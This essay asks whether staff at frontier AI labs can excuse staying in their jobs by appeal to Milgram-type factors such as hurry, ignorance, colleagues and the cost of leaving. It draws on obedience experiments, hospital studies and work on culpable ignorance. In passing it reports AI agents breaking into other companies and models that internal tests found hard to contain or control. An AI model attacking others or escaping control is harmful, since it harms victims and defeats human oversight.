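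Students were counted as challenging the doctor only if they said something direct, such as that he had to stop. Of the 59 students, 38 (64%) did so, after 77 seconds on average. Violato and colleagues report that every student realised something was wrong and the patient was in danger. Those who never challenged the doctor often read out the falling oxygen level repeatedly or made suggestions that he ignored.

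To raise the mental load, the researchers added a second actor to some of the sessions as the patient's distraught sister, who questioned both the doctor and the student. With the sister present, 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor, compared with 13 of 30 without her, although the researchers had expected the distraction to reduce challenges. Nearly all of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 of whom spoke up when she was present and 6 of 20 when she was not. Among the paramedic students, the difference was not significant.

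Violato and colleagues did not measure mental load, so their result does not show that distraction makes people braver. They suggest that the sister drew attention to how urgent the situation was. She was also a frightened relative standing next to a student who was wondering whether to speak. Her presence probably had the same effect as the learner's presence in the room in Milgram's experiments, and that effect outweighed any harm from being busy. The result therefore does not refute Burger, but it does suggest that a calm room can be a bad place for deciding to object, which is a problem for the assumption that quiet reflection favours refusal.

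The same experiment also tested reflection more directly. A week before the simulation, the researchers had asked some of the students to write about how obedience could lead to medical errors and how they would prevent one. The others wrote about something harmless, such as a favourite holiday. The exercise made no difference to how many challenged the doctor. Although all of the students had also practised speaking up in class about two weeks before the study began, 36% failed to speak up in the simulation. One instructor remarked that they should all have done so.

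These students had time to think about obedience beforehand, without pressure, but it did not help them. Advance warning did not help the participants in the Utrecht experiments either. However, the students did only one writing task, which did not involve much reflection, and they did not know its purpose. Burger also had in mind thinking about an order one has already received, which differs from thinking about obedience in general.

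### Quick lies and distant victims

A much larger body of evidence concerns lying. Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 experiments in which a total of 12,711 people could gain by lying, for instance by misreporting a die roll that only they had seen. In each experiment, the researchers pushed some participants towards relying on intuition, by rushing them, tiring them or giving them something to memorise, and left the others alone.

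The effect seemed to depend on who the lie would hurt. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If half of people would have lied anyway, about 59% would lie when relying on intuition. When the victim was concrete, such as another participant, intuition had no significant effect. In the seven most precise experiments, intuition made people more honest towards a concrete victim. Köbis et al. suggest that an intuitive reluctance to hurt others cancels out the intuitive pull of self-interest, but only when the lie would hurt a particular person.

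If obedience followed the same pattern, hurry would explain little about Milgram's participants, who had met their victim just beforehand. It would matter more for the staff of a frontier lab. They cannot name the people their work may harm, and that is when quick decisions go wrong and slower ones do better. Time to think would then help an employee more than Burger's few minutes would have helped a participant.

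I would not rely much on this. Only 14 of the experiments used time pressure, and only 16 had a concrete victim. The difference between the two kinds of victim narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052), and results varied widely across experiments. Research on dishonesty has also had failed replications, retractions and allegations of data fraud. And people who lie about a die roll break a rule for their own benefit, while Milgram's participants were doing as they were told and mostly hated it.

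The experiments leave Burger's guess plausible but unproven. Hurry can stop people from noticing that they have a moral decision to make, but there is little evidence that it kept people at the shock panel once they had noticed.

### Having time, using it and using it well

Suppose three engineers join a frontier lab on the same day and are all still there three years later. Ines has never asked whether she should work there. Paul asks himself every few months, usually after reading something alarming, and each time he goes over his reasons for staying until he feels better. Mei has written down what would make her leave, has talked to two people who resigned, and has changed teams once as a result. All three had the same amount of time to think, but Ines didn't use it, Paul used it badly, and Mei used it about as well as anyone can expect.

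According to the argument that time removes the excuse, hurry can excuse people because it takes away their chance to see or weigh the reasons against an act. All three engineers had that chance for years, so none of them can plead hurry. On the fair opportunity account, people who ignore an opportunity still had it. A student who has three weeks to write an essay and starts the night before is short of time that night, but the lack of time is no excuse.

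This seems right for Ines. Paul is a harder case because he did reflect, and reflecting may have kept him there. Violato and colleagues summarise a view in moral psychology that people first reach a moral judgment by intuition and then reason to support it. Rozeboom's business ethics text *Milgram* lists rationalisation, social influence and misplaced incentives among the things that make it hard to reason well in a company. If these accounts are right, Paul may have become better at defending his job over three years without making a better decision about it. Unlike the participants who trembled at the panel, he has had plenty of time to talk himself out of any discomfort.

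Moral reasoning surely tends to go wrong when one conclusion is much more comfortable than the other, so the question is whether Paul could have noticed this happening. The stronger claim, that moral reasoning only ever supports a verdict already reached, would excuse everyone who has ever argued himself into something. It is also hard to reconcile with the results on lying, in which people who were free to deliberate lied less to abstract victims.

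An employee who misuses his time to think could often have noticed it. Suppose that before July 2026 he stayed because he thought his company's agents would never attack anyone, and that since July he has stayed because a company whose agents attack people needs careful staff like him. Either reason might be good, but because his reason reversed and his conclusion didn't change, he has cause to suspect that neither was why he stayed. He could ask himself what evidence would make him leave, or put the question to a friend with nothing to gain from the answer. If he could have made such checks and avoided them, misusing his time does not excuse him. It may make him more blameworthy, because he has endorsed several times what a hurried person only did. Darley and Batson thought that the situation is likely to control an instant decision, such as whether to stop and help, while a person's character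 has more room to shape a considered one, so character should also have room to shape a decision to stay in a job.

A defender of the excuse has a better reply, based on evidence that having time hardly changes what people do. If students who had practised speaking up and thought about obedience beforehand failed about as often as anyone else, then perhaps hurry was never what made people obey, and whatever did still affects the employee. I think this is correct. Her years of reflection rule out the excuse that she had no chance to think, but they do not show that it was easy for her to act on what she thought. The effect of colleagues, or of a slow change in her own judgment, needs to be assessed separately.

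### Twelve chances to leave

Time also gives people more chances to refuse. In the baseline condition, 35% of participants stopped before the last switch. If employees reconsidered their jobs every month, and each time 35% of those remaining decided to leave regardless of their earlier decisions, about 0.6% (0.65^12) would remain after a year.

| How often they reconsider | Still employed after a year, out of 1,000 |
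|---|---|
| Once a year | 650 |
| Every three months | 179 |
| Every month | 6 |

Frontier labs have not lost nearly all their staff in this way. But the calculation depends on assumptions that probably don't hold, so this doesn't establish that the remaining staff have each failed to refuse a dozen times and deserve more blame than a participant who failed once.

The decisions are not independent, and Milgram's results show how strongly one can influence the next. About one participant in six had stopped by the learner's first demand for release, at 150 volts. Of those who went further, 79% pressed all 20 remaining switches even though the protests continued, which is equivalent to about 1.2% of those remaining stopping at each switch. One explanation, which Burger takes from the psychologist Dominic Packer, is that participants decided at 150 volts whether the learner's wish to leave outweighed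 the experimenter's wish to go on, and that every further press reinforced their answer. An employee who settles the question in her first month may likewise only confirm her answer in the next eleven reviews.

People also differ, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody's earlier choices influenced their later ones. If 35% of the staff would leave as soon as they thought about it and the other 65% never would, then 650 people remain after the first month and the same 650 after the twelfth. For any group with a 35% rate at the first review, the number remaining after twelve months lies somewhere between 650 and the six in the table. If it is near 650, the extra months add very little evidence about how well anyone withstands repeated pressure.

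Another problem is that an employee may never consider whether to leave. Participants in the laboratory had to press each switch, and the experimenter gave an order whenever they hesitated. An employee doesn't have to do anything in particular to stay. No manager tells her that she has no other choice and must go on, and a month in which she doesn't think about leaving looks the same as one in which she thinks about it and decides to stay. She may face the decision only once or twice a year, perhaps when she reads about an incident or when her team takes on a project that worries her. Without orders, it is easier for her to stay without deciding to, but it is also harder for her to claim that anyone pressed her to stay.

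Finally, she may think that staying is right. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary. They had evidently thought about the danger, and they were still employed when they signed. Some may believe that they can do more about the danger from inside, while others may have signed partly to feel better about staying. Either way, it does not make sense to count each month as another failure to refuse. They have nothing to excuse if they are right to stay. If they are wrong, the fault lies in how they formed that belief, which they may have done only once.

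### Deadlines and a delay

Employees are sometimes rushed. An engineer might notice an odd test result at eleven at night, when her company plans to release the model at nine the next morning. Everyone is waiting for her part, and she tells herself that the result is probably a glitch. She is in a similar position to the seminarians who were late for their talks, and if the result turns out to have been a warning, she is less to blame for missing it that night because she was in a hurry.

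Being rushed during a release does little to excuse what an engineer does the following week. In the obedience experiments, the shocks followed one another within minutes, and participants could not take them back. A company can withdraw a model, or at least fix it, and the engineer can raise the matter after she has slept. If she has been through several releases, she also knows that they end in a rush, so she could have asked beforehand for a rule letting anyone halt one. Brink's contrast between soldiers under fire and prison guards applies within a single job, where a few frantic hours may come amid months that are calmer.

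The rush is also partly the company's choice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main purposes were better security for the model and better alignment, and denied that any incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

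How much time this created is debatable. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Research also continued during the pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. ABC News also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An employee who made up her mind a year ago was therefore judging a slower company, and one who takes a month to reflect now has about twice as much change to consider.

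Anthropic's staff may have been as busy as ever with security and alignment during the six weeks, so they did not necessarily have time to reflect. Amodei does not list reconsidering whether to work there at all among the purposes of the delay. But his decision makes it harder for an employee to argue that competition leaves a frontier lab no room to stop and think. Anthropic put off training its next model without an incident to force it, even though its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

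## Deception, inexperience and professional knowledge

Someone with plenty of time to think can still go wrong if others have lied to her about the facts. Milgram gave his participants a false purpose, a planted learner, a rigged draw and a carefully faked shock machine. Its panel was engraved with the name of a manufacturer, the Dyson Instrument Company of Waltham, Massachusetts, and a battery inside supplied the sample shock, the only real one.

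The experimenter also made the procedure look safe. According to Milgram, the experimenter put paste on the electrode "to avoid blisters and burns" and said the straps were there to limit the learner's movements. He repeated his assurance about tissue damage whenever a participant asked about lasting injury. Before the real list began, participants had done a practice run on ten words, which took them up to 105 volts.

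These lies affect blame in opposite directions. The lie about the generator gives participants no excuse, because it made them think they were doing something worse than they were. Only the lies that made the act seem better than it would have been with real shocks could excuse them. Participants believed that the learner could not be injured, that the research was valuable, and that they had been equally likely to be assigned the learner's role. Milgram thought that a fair draw left the learner no grounds to complain about his role. He added that participants could take the learner's answers, which continued up to 300 volts, as a sign that the learner was still willing to take part.

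A participant who relied on these beliefs can plead *factual ignorance*, which means not knowing what one is doing or its likely results. *Moral ignorance* means knowing the facts but not knowing that the act is wrong. Most people accept that factual ignorance can excuse, as with the cook and the mislabelled mushrooms, but philosophers disagree about whether moral ignorance ever does.

### What participants said afterwards

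After the sessions, the actor who had played the experimenter interviewed participants and secretly recorded the interviews. In *Explaining Milgram*, Turowetz and Hollander used 117 of these interviews from five versions of the experiment: one with spoken protests, one with the learner in the same room, one with women as participants, one in a run-down office building, and one in which the participant and the learner were friends or relatives. In 91 of the interviews, the participant gave at least one reason for continuing or stopping. Of these participants, 46 had obeyed to the end and 45 had not.

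Of the 46 who obeyed, 33 (72%) said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed, 59% said they had followed instructions, and 24% mentioned the importance of the experiment. About 10% said they were fulfilling a contract, as Jarrett (2017) reports in *Most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Many gave more than one reason, and the percentages imply that at least 14 of the 46 said both that the learner was unharmed and that they were following instructions.

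Jarrett quotes one participant who told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". Another had "just figured that somebody had let him out". The first man trusted the person in charge, and the second guessed what had happened in the next room. Neither remark shows that the speaker had seen through the experiment. Turowetz and Hollander think that participants began by assuming that everything was normal, and that many tried to keep assuming this when the learner protested.

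If the 33 were telling the truth, their excuse is ignorance rather than pressure. A person under pressure sees a strong reason to stop but finds it hard to act on, whereas these people say they saw no such reason. A getaway driver who sincerely thinks his passengers are withdrawing their own money has a better excuse than one whom the robbers have threatened, and his excuse does not depend on how much courage anyone could expect of him. The excuse is also harder to extend to other people. An employee can use it only if she too believes that nobody will come to harm. And if participants obeyed because they believed this, their obedience is little evidence of how people behave when they know they are doing serious harm.

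Even for the participants, this excuse covers only part of what they did. In the 1963 condition, Milgram asked people to rate how painful the last few shocks had been on a 14-point scale, and the average answer was 13.42. The interviews that Turowetz and Hollander studied came from other conditions, but the two findings are easy to reconcile, because the experimenter had said the shocks were painful but not dangerous. A participant who believed him could say he did not know he was risking the learner's life, but he still thought he was causing severe pain to a man who had demanded to be let go.

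Another problem is that participants gave these reasons after the event, to the man who had given the orders. Saying that nobody got hurt was about as comfortable an explanation as they could have given. The interviews are better evidence than the surveys Milgram posted weeks or months later, because by then, as Jarrett points out, participants had learned what the study was about. But the interviews still came a few minutes after the experiment, which is long enough for people to find a reason for what they have just done. Turowetz and Hollander accept that the link between people's behaviour and their later explanations is not direct.

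For Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Doris and two co-authors went back to Milgram's data and found that people who obeyed and people who refused reported very similar levels of belief in the experiment. They also ask why participants would have been so upset if they had known that the shocks were fake. The psychologist Gina Perry, who reanalysed an unpublished test of Milgram's with three colleagues, disagrees. She told PsyPost, in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), that some participants were convinced and others were not, and that they "responded accordingly".

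The disagreement matters less for the 33 than it might seem. A participant could believe that the shocks were real but that a Yale scientist would not let them do any damage. Two groups that believed equally in the shocks could therefore differ in how dangerous they thought the shocks were.

Even if a participant honestly reports having believed that the learner was safe, we don't know when he began to believe it. According to Turowetz and Hollander, once the learner's protests no longer fitted a normal experiment, many participants searched for evidence that he was in no real danger. A participant who did so because he wanted to get to the end is partly responsible for his own ignorance. In his defence, the setting was so new to him that he was badly placed to do better. Milgram noted that it was unclear what a psychologist may ask of people, and that participants had nobody to discuss it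 with.

### Orders in a hospital

Nurses and doctors have training, written rules and usually a colleague nearby, all of which those participants lacked. In a study that Charles Hofling and his colleagues published in 1966, a man telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, he introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met, and sent them to the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The maximum daily dose on the box was 10 mg, but he told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg, saying that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

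Hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, but 21 of the 22 nurses began to comply. A hidden observer stopped them before any patient received the drug, which was actually a sugar pill.

The nurses needed no special knowledge to refuse, because the box and the rules gave them enough reason. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had noticed it but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed at anyone who refused. Because the nurses were used to seeing this rule broken, they were unlikely to take another breach as a warning.

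Hofling's team did not vary the conditions, so they could not show whether the nurses complied because of the doctor's rank, the hurry, the unfamiliar drug or the habits of the ward. They described the same call to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said that they would refuse. These were different people at a different hospital with nothing at stake, so the gap between 31 predicted refusals and one actual refusal is only a rough guide to how badly people predict their own behaviour. Simply Psychology cites a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues that found a similar error when 414 adults predicted behaviour in Milgram's experiment. The participants expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Half of them had learned of the 65% figure, but this did not significantly change their predictions for themselves. An employee who says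 that she would leave if the work became dangerous may well mean it, but her saying so is weak evidence that she would.

Rank and Jacobson tried a similar telephone order in 1977 and got a very different result. They called 18 hospital nurses, used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and told them to give a patient an overdose of Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the drug.

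Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues together, so nobody can say which change made the difference. A known doctor's name should, if anything, make an order seem more legitimate, so the drug and the colleagues seem more likely explanations, although a known doctor may also be easier to question. Rank and Jacobson stressed the drug. According to Simply Psychology, they thought a nurse who knew what an overdose would do could more easily justify defying the doctor. JoVE's *Obedience* instead credits the chance to discuss the decision with others, which also fits the data.

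The largest of the three studies, *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), filmed 48 paediatric teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered the drug procainamide at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Half of the teams (24 of 48) carried out the order.

Teams that challenged the order weakly were more likely to follow it, which is almost true by definition. Teams were also more likely to follow it when the actor behaved more hierarchically, although how a team treated him may have affected this. The rate of compliance differed between hospitals, so local habits may matter.

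*A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* (O'Neill, White and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the same programme, a day of teamwork training at four Canadian children's hospitals. Clinicians went through four simulated emergencies, and the one with the incorrect order came second or third, after they had begun to learn about communication and decision-making. They also knew they were in a training simulation, which ought to have made it easier to speak up.

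The table compares the three results. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each underlying rate.

| Study | Who received the order | Order | Complied | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling (1966) | 22 nurses at work | Double dose of an unknown drug, from an unknown doctor by telephone | 21 (95%) | 77% to almost 100% |
| Rank and Jacobson (1977) | 18 nurses at work | Overdose of Valium, in a known doctor's name by telephone | 2 (11%) | 1% to 35% |
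| Delaloye and colleagues | 48 teams in a simulation | Wrong dose and method, from a senior doctor in the room | 24 (50%) | 35% to 65% |

The samples are small, but chance cannot account for the gap between the two telephone studies. Delaloye's teams cannot be compared directly with the nurses, because a team can follow an order that several of its members think is wrong.

Expertise seems to protect people best when they recognise the danger at once and can say what it is, as the nurses could with Valium. It protects them less when the drug is new, and not at all if they don't read the label. People who know better also don't always refuse. In a simulation reported in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), most anaesthesia trainees obeyed a supervisor who told them to give blood to a patient who had explicitly refused it on religious grounds.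 Their obedience was not due to a lack of medical knowledge. When the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy, most trainees did not even question the order.

Professionals defer for good reasons as well as bad ones. In *An Exploration of Deference Behaviours Exhibited within the Paediatric Resuscitation Environment*, a master's thesis on such teams, Delaloye (2017) observes that deferring to physicians often makes care appropriate and efficient. Violato and colleagues cite the same research to argue that deference lets staff limit their mental load and concentrate on a single task. A nurse who checked everything from first principles would endanger patients. Deference does harm in the rare case where the senior person is wrong, and by then the habit may have worked well for years.

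### Blame for not knowing

A nurse who overlooks the dose on the box doesn't know that she is about to give too much. Most people would still blame her, because reading the box is part of her job. This is *culpable ignorance*, which means not knowing something because of an earlier failure for which one is to blame. Philosophers call it *tracing* when people base blame for a later act on an earlier choice that led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but we can trace his blame back to when he started drinking, knowing he would drive home.

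Holly Smith gave the standard analysis in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its sight. He would have known of the danger if he had read the latest issue. Smith calls his failure to read a *benighting act*, an act or omission through which someone fails to improve his knowledge or makes it worse. The treatment is the *unwitting wrongful act*, which he commits because of his ignorance. His blame for not reading carries over to the treatment only if the harm falls within the risk he knew he was running when he neglected the journal.

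It is harder to say exactly what the doctor is to blame for. At the bedside he wants to help the baby and does what he thinks best. On one view, he is to blame only for not reading the journal issue, so a colleague who also skipped it but never treated such a baby is just as much to blame. On the other view, he is to blame for the baby's injury too, and his colleague was lucky. Smith shows that the first view has much in its favor if blame depends on the motives behind an act, since the doctor had no bad motive when he turned on the oxygen. On that view, an AI lab employee who ignored safety warnings would be just as much to blame as everyone else who ignored them, whether or not her own project ended in disaster.

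Gideon Rosen built a sceptical argument on the same structure in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). He argues that someone who acts from ignorance, factual or moral, is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and that she is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier act for which she is to blame. But she may have done the earlier act in ignorance too, perhaps not realising that she ought to look into the matter, and then the same question arises again. The chain can end only in an act that she believed, all things considered, she should not do. Such acts may be common, but they are very hard to distinguish from cases in which a person briefly persuaded herself that the act was all right. Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame for anything.

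This would help excuse Ines, the engineer who has spent three years at a frontier lab without asking whether she should work there. If it never occurred to her that she ought to ask, she did not knowingly neglect anything, and Rosen would ask what earlier failure made her so incurious. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to correct if their failure to correct it comes from something like laziness, incuriosity or overconfidence, even if they never noticed that failure. Rosen can answer that it is unreasonable to expect a person to do what she sees no reason to do.

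FitzPatrick's position is closer to the fair opportunity account, on which blame depends on what someone was able to see, not just what she saw. It also fits professional practice. A hospital would not excuse a nurse because it had never occurred to her to read labels, since her training was supposed to teach her to. Ines works with systems that her own industry describes as dangerous, and she could have found the arguments in an afternoon. Rosen's argument shows that pointing out what she didn't know is not enough to justify blaming her, but it doesn't show that she lacked the opportunity to find out.

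Other people take steps to remain ignorant. In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal philosopher David Luban discusses lawyers who avoid asking their clients certain questions, and executives who would rather their subordinates did not tell them everything. He distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox keeps himself ignorant so that he can proceed and later deny responsibility. An ostrich looks away because knowing would force her to make a decision she dreads. The fox has no excuse, since his ignorance is part of the plan. With the ostrich, Luban thinks it matters what she would have done if she had known.

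We can also ask whether Hofling's nurses would have acted differently had they known about the overdose, although nothing suggests that they deliberately avoided finding out. Of the 22 nurses, 21 complied, and about half of those 21 had noticed the overdose. If the others had read the box properly, most of them would probably have complied too. Their ignorance was real, but it made little difference to what they did, so it doesn't excuse them much. We can't check this for Milgram's 33, because nobody in the laboratory told them that the shocks might kill.

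### What lab staff know

Milgram went to great trouble to deceive his participants, so their ignorance was not wilful. Frontier lab staff have no such excuse about the general danger, because their own leaders have announced it. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development was the most important thing the company had published in a while.

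Both statements appear in a report for Axios by Mills (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*, which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Her sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

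Two dozen unnamed sources cannot establish how many employees "many" refers to, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the report shows that these doubts are circulating inside the companies, where a colleague could hear them in ordinary conversation.

If Milgram's experimenter had said that nobody knew whether the shocks were deadly, that he was worried about it himself, and that the participant should please continue, it would be very hard for a participant to claim he had thought the procedure was safe. But a leader's warnings can also reassure people. An employee may think that executives who worry so openly would surely stop if things became serious, which is almost word for word what the participant told the experimenter. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may slow down or hold back even when it costs money, but employees at several frontier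 companies said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An employee who has heard both has less reason than the participant had to leave the matter to the people in charge, though it is disputed whether repeated warnings remove her excuse altogether.

Rosen's argument gives the least help to employees who share the fear. Someone who believes that companies should stop training new models, but helps to start the next training run anyway, may be doing what she thinks she shouldn't, and even Rosen would blame her for that. The doubts that Mills describes may not go that far. An employee can think that a model is unsafe to release and still think that her own work on it is right, perhaps because she is trying to make it safer, or because she expects the company to keep it for internal use. She may be wrong to rely on the second reason, since the Anthropic spokesperson said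 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Whether blame can be traced back to the decision to join a lab depends on when the person joined. Someone who came ten years ago to teach software to play video games could hardly have foreseen agents that break into other companies, so her decision to join has little bearing on her blame today. A later choice, such as accepting a transfer to a team that trains agents, is more likely to matter. Someone who joined in the autumn of 2026 had months of news about such break-ins to consider.

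An employee can also know about the danger in general without knowing what her own company has found. An engineer who makes the chips run faster may never see the results of tests that check whether a model can escape its sandbox, and companies have good security reasons to limit who sees them. If nobody tells her that a test went badly, she is not to blame for not knowing. But she usually knows that such tests take place, and she can ask about them. If the company refuses to answer, she still has an excuse for not knowing the result, but she has to take the refusal into account.

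Paul, who goes over his reasons for staying whenever he reads something alarming, might not ask because he suspects he wouldn't like the answer, which would make him one of Luban's ostriches. If he would resign over a bad result, his fear of finding out has kept him in a job that he himself would reject. If he would stay anyway, he can't offer his ignorance as the reason he stayed. A manager who asks his staff to keep bad results out of their written reports is closer to Luban's fox.

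Even the most senior researchers have never experienced an AI catastrophe, and knowing how to train a model is not the same as knowing how a far more capable one would behave. The nurses who refused to give too much Valium, by contrast, could rely on existing medical knowledge about overdoses of the drug. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. An engineer with ten years' experience is about as unfamiliar with that prospect as Hofling's nurses were with Astroten, and has no equivalent of the maximum dose printed on the drug's box.

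An honest misjudgment about something so new is easier to forgive than a failure to read a label, but inexperience is a limited excuse because the employee knows that she is inexperienced. A nurse who has never heard of a drug can look it up, ask the pharmacist or wait for the doctor, and her unfamiliarity with it is her reason to do so. Milgram's participants also knew that they were inexperienced, but when they asked the expert in the room, he told them that the shocks would do no lasting damage. An employee who asks her own company's researchers about the next model may well be told that they don't know.

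## Colleagues and the freedom to leave

In Milgram's baseline condition, the only person a participant could ask for advice was the man giving the orders. An employee of a frontier lab can ask a colleague, and she can resign if the answer worries her. Both differences seem to count against the excuse, though colleagues can also make it harder to object, and Milgram's participants were free to leave too.

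### Peers who refuse

In one variation, Milgram had two accomplices pose as fellow volunteers and work alongside the participant. One refused to continue after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts. The experimenter then asked the real participant to go on. Burger recounts that only 10% went to the last switch, compared with about two in three when participants faced the experimenter alone. Having two peers refuse had much the same effect in the Utrecht experiments.

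Burger tried a milder version in his replication. Participants watched a single accomplice refuse, rather quietly, to go beyond 90 volts. Obedience did not fall significantly.

The psychologist Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, advises against comparing Burger's result with Milgram's, because Burger changed the number of rebels, the drama of the refusal and its timing all at once. The two results therefore don't establish that one quiet objector has no influence and two dramatic ones have a great deal. Burger moved the refusal forward to make it easier for participants to stop early, which may have backfired. At 90 volts the learner had not yet asked to be let out, so the accomplice could have passed for someone with a weak stomach. Milgram's first rebel stopped just after the learner had demanded his release, so the participant, who had heard the same demand,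 could see what the rebel was objecting to.

The Milgram excuse depends on the claim that most people would have gone along, but whatever the explanation, only 10% did so after watching two others refuse. An employee who has seen colleagues refuse openly, for reasons she could follow, therefore has a weaker excuse than a participant in the baseline condition. Her position still differs somewhat from that of the participants who saw the rebels, because in the laboratory everyone else doing the job had refused, whereas two resignations from a company of 5,000 leave 4,998 people at work.

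### Colleagues who stay

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had left AI labs with similar warnings before. This time, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

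Milgram's rebels objected and stopped. A colleague who agrees that the work is dangerous but stays suggests to onlookers both that the danger is real and that a well-informed person can live with working there. Neither Milgram nor Burger tested a peer who said the learner was in danger but kept giving shocks, so we don't know which message has more influence. The colleague may have a good reason to stay, such as making the models safer. But a new recruit on another team sees only that he is still there, and may conclude that her own job is fine without asking whether his reason applies to it.

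Departures also change who is left. Take an imaginary team of 100 people, 20 of whom think its work is wrong. Each year half of the objectors resign, and the company replaces them with recruits, of whom one in 20 objects. After two years the team has only five or six objectors. The share who are content with the work has risen from 80% to about 94%, although nobody has changed their mind. A new recruit who looks to her colleagues for guidance will find that nearly all of them are content, and she may mistake their agreement for evidence about the work.

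Colleagues can still give an employee information that the baseline participants lacked. The nurses who refused to give too much Valium could consult one another, which may have helped them. Miller lists the effect of being able to discuss the task with others beforehand among the questions that nobody had fully tested in Milgram's set-up. An employee can have such discussions every day, but mostly with people who have decided to stay. She can correct for this by talking to people who left, as Mei did when she sought out two who had resigned. If she never does, her colleagues' agreement is only a weak excuse for thinking that her work is harmless, because she could easily have found out who had left.

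### Free to stop

Milgram's participants lost nothing by stopping, and Burger made this even clearer in his experiment. He repeatedly told participants that they could leave at any time and still keep their $50. Even so, 70% were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. Miller points out that participants heard contradictory messages, because Burger's experimenter also used Milgram's fourth prod, telling them they had no other choice. But they could hardly have thought their money was at risk.

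Most people stayed although they would have lost no money by leaving, so other pressures must have kept them there. Miller suggests several, including fear of defying an authority and reluctance to make a scene or ruin the project. To stop, a participant had to tell a scientist to his face that he would not do what he had agreed to do, and many people will put up with a great deal to avoid such a conversation.

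People could resist these pressures. Miller counted 540 participants in the 16 of Milgram's variations where an authority ordered people to shock a protesting learner, and 324 of them (60%) refused at some point. Participants in these variations were as free to leave as those in the baseline condition, so the number who left depended on the rest of the setting.

Refusals also depended on timing. In Packer's analysis of eight variations, which Miller cites, 37% of those who refused did so when the learner first demanded to be released, and no more than 11% did so at any other point. Leaving seems to be easier just after something happens that anyone would accept as a reason. Such moments are rare in most jobs, so an employee who waits for one may wait for years.

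In another way, resigning is easier than stopping the experiment. People resign all the time, for better pay or to look after a sick parent, and an employee can resign without accusing anyone. She can also choose when to do it and rehearse what she will say. So the embarrassment that probably kept many participants from stopping is a poor excuse for someone who has stayed in a job for three years. If the difficulty of leaving excuses her, it must be because of what she would lose.

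### Threats and forgone gains

Some losses excuse more than others. A landlord who tells a tenant to lie to the police or lose her flat is threatening her. A stranger who offers her £10,000 for the same lie is not, however badly she needs the money, because refusing leaves her where she was before. The usual test, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Coercion* (1969), compares what will happen if a person refuses with what she could have expected, or had a right to, if nobody had made the demand or offer. Refusing to give in to a threat leaves her worse off than that, while turning down an offer means only that she forgoes a gain.

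Duress requires a threat. The Model Penal Code specifically requires the use or threat of unlawful force against a person, so a court that followed it would not count the loss of a salary or visa. Moral duress can be broader, but it does not cover a forgone gain, because the prospect of a gain, however strong a temptation, is not a threat.

Employees who resign from a frontier lab face losses on both sides of this distinction. Much of the pay at these companies is equity (shares or rights to shares), which *vests* when the employee has worked long enough to own it.

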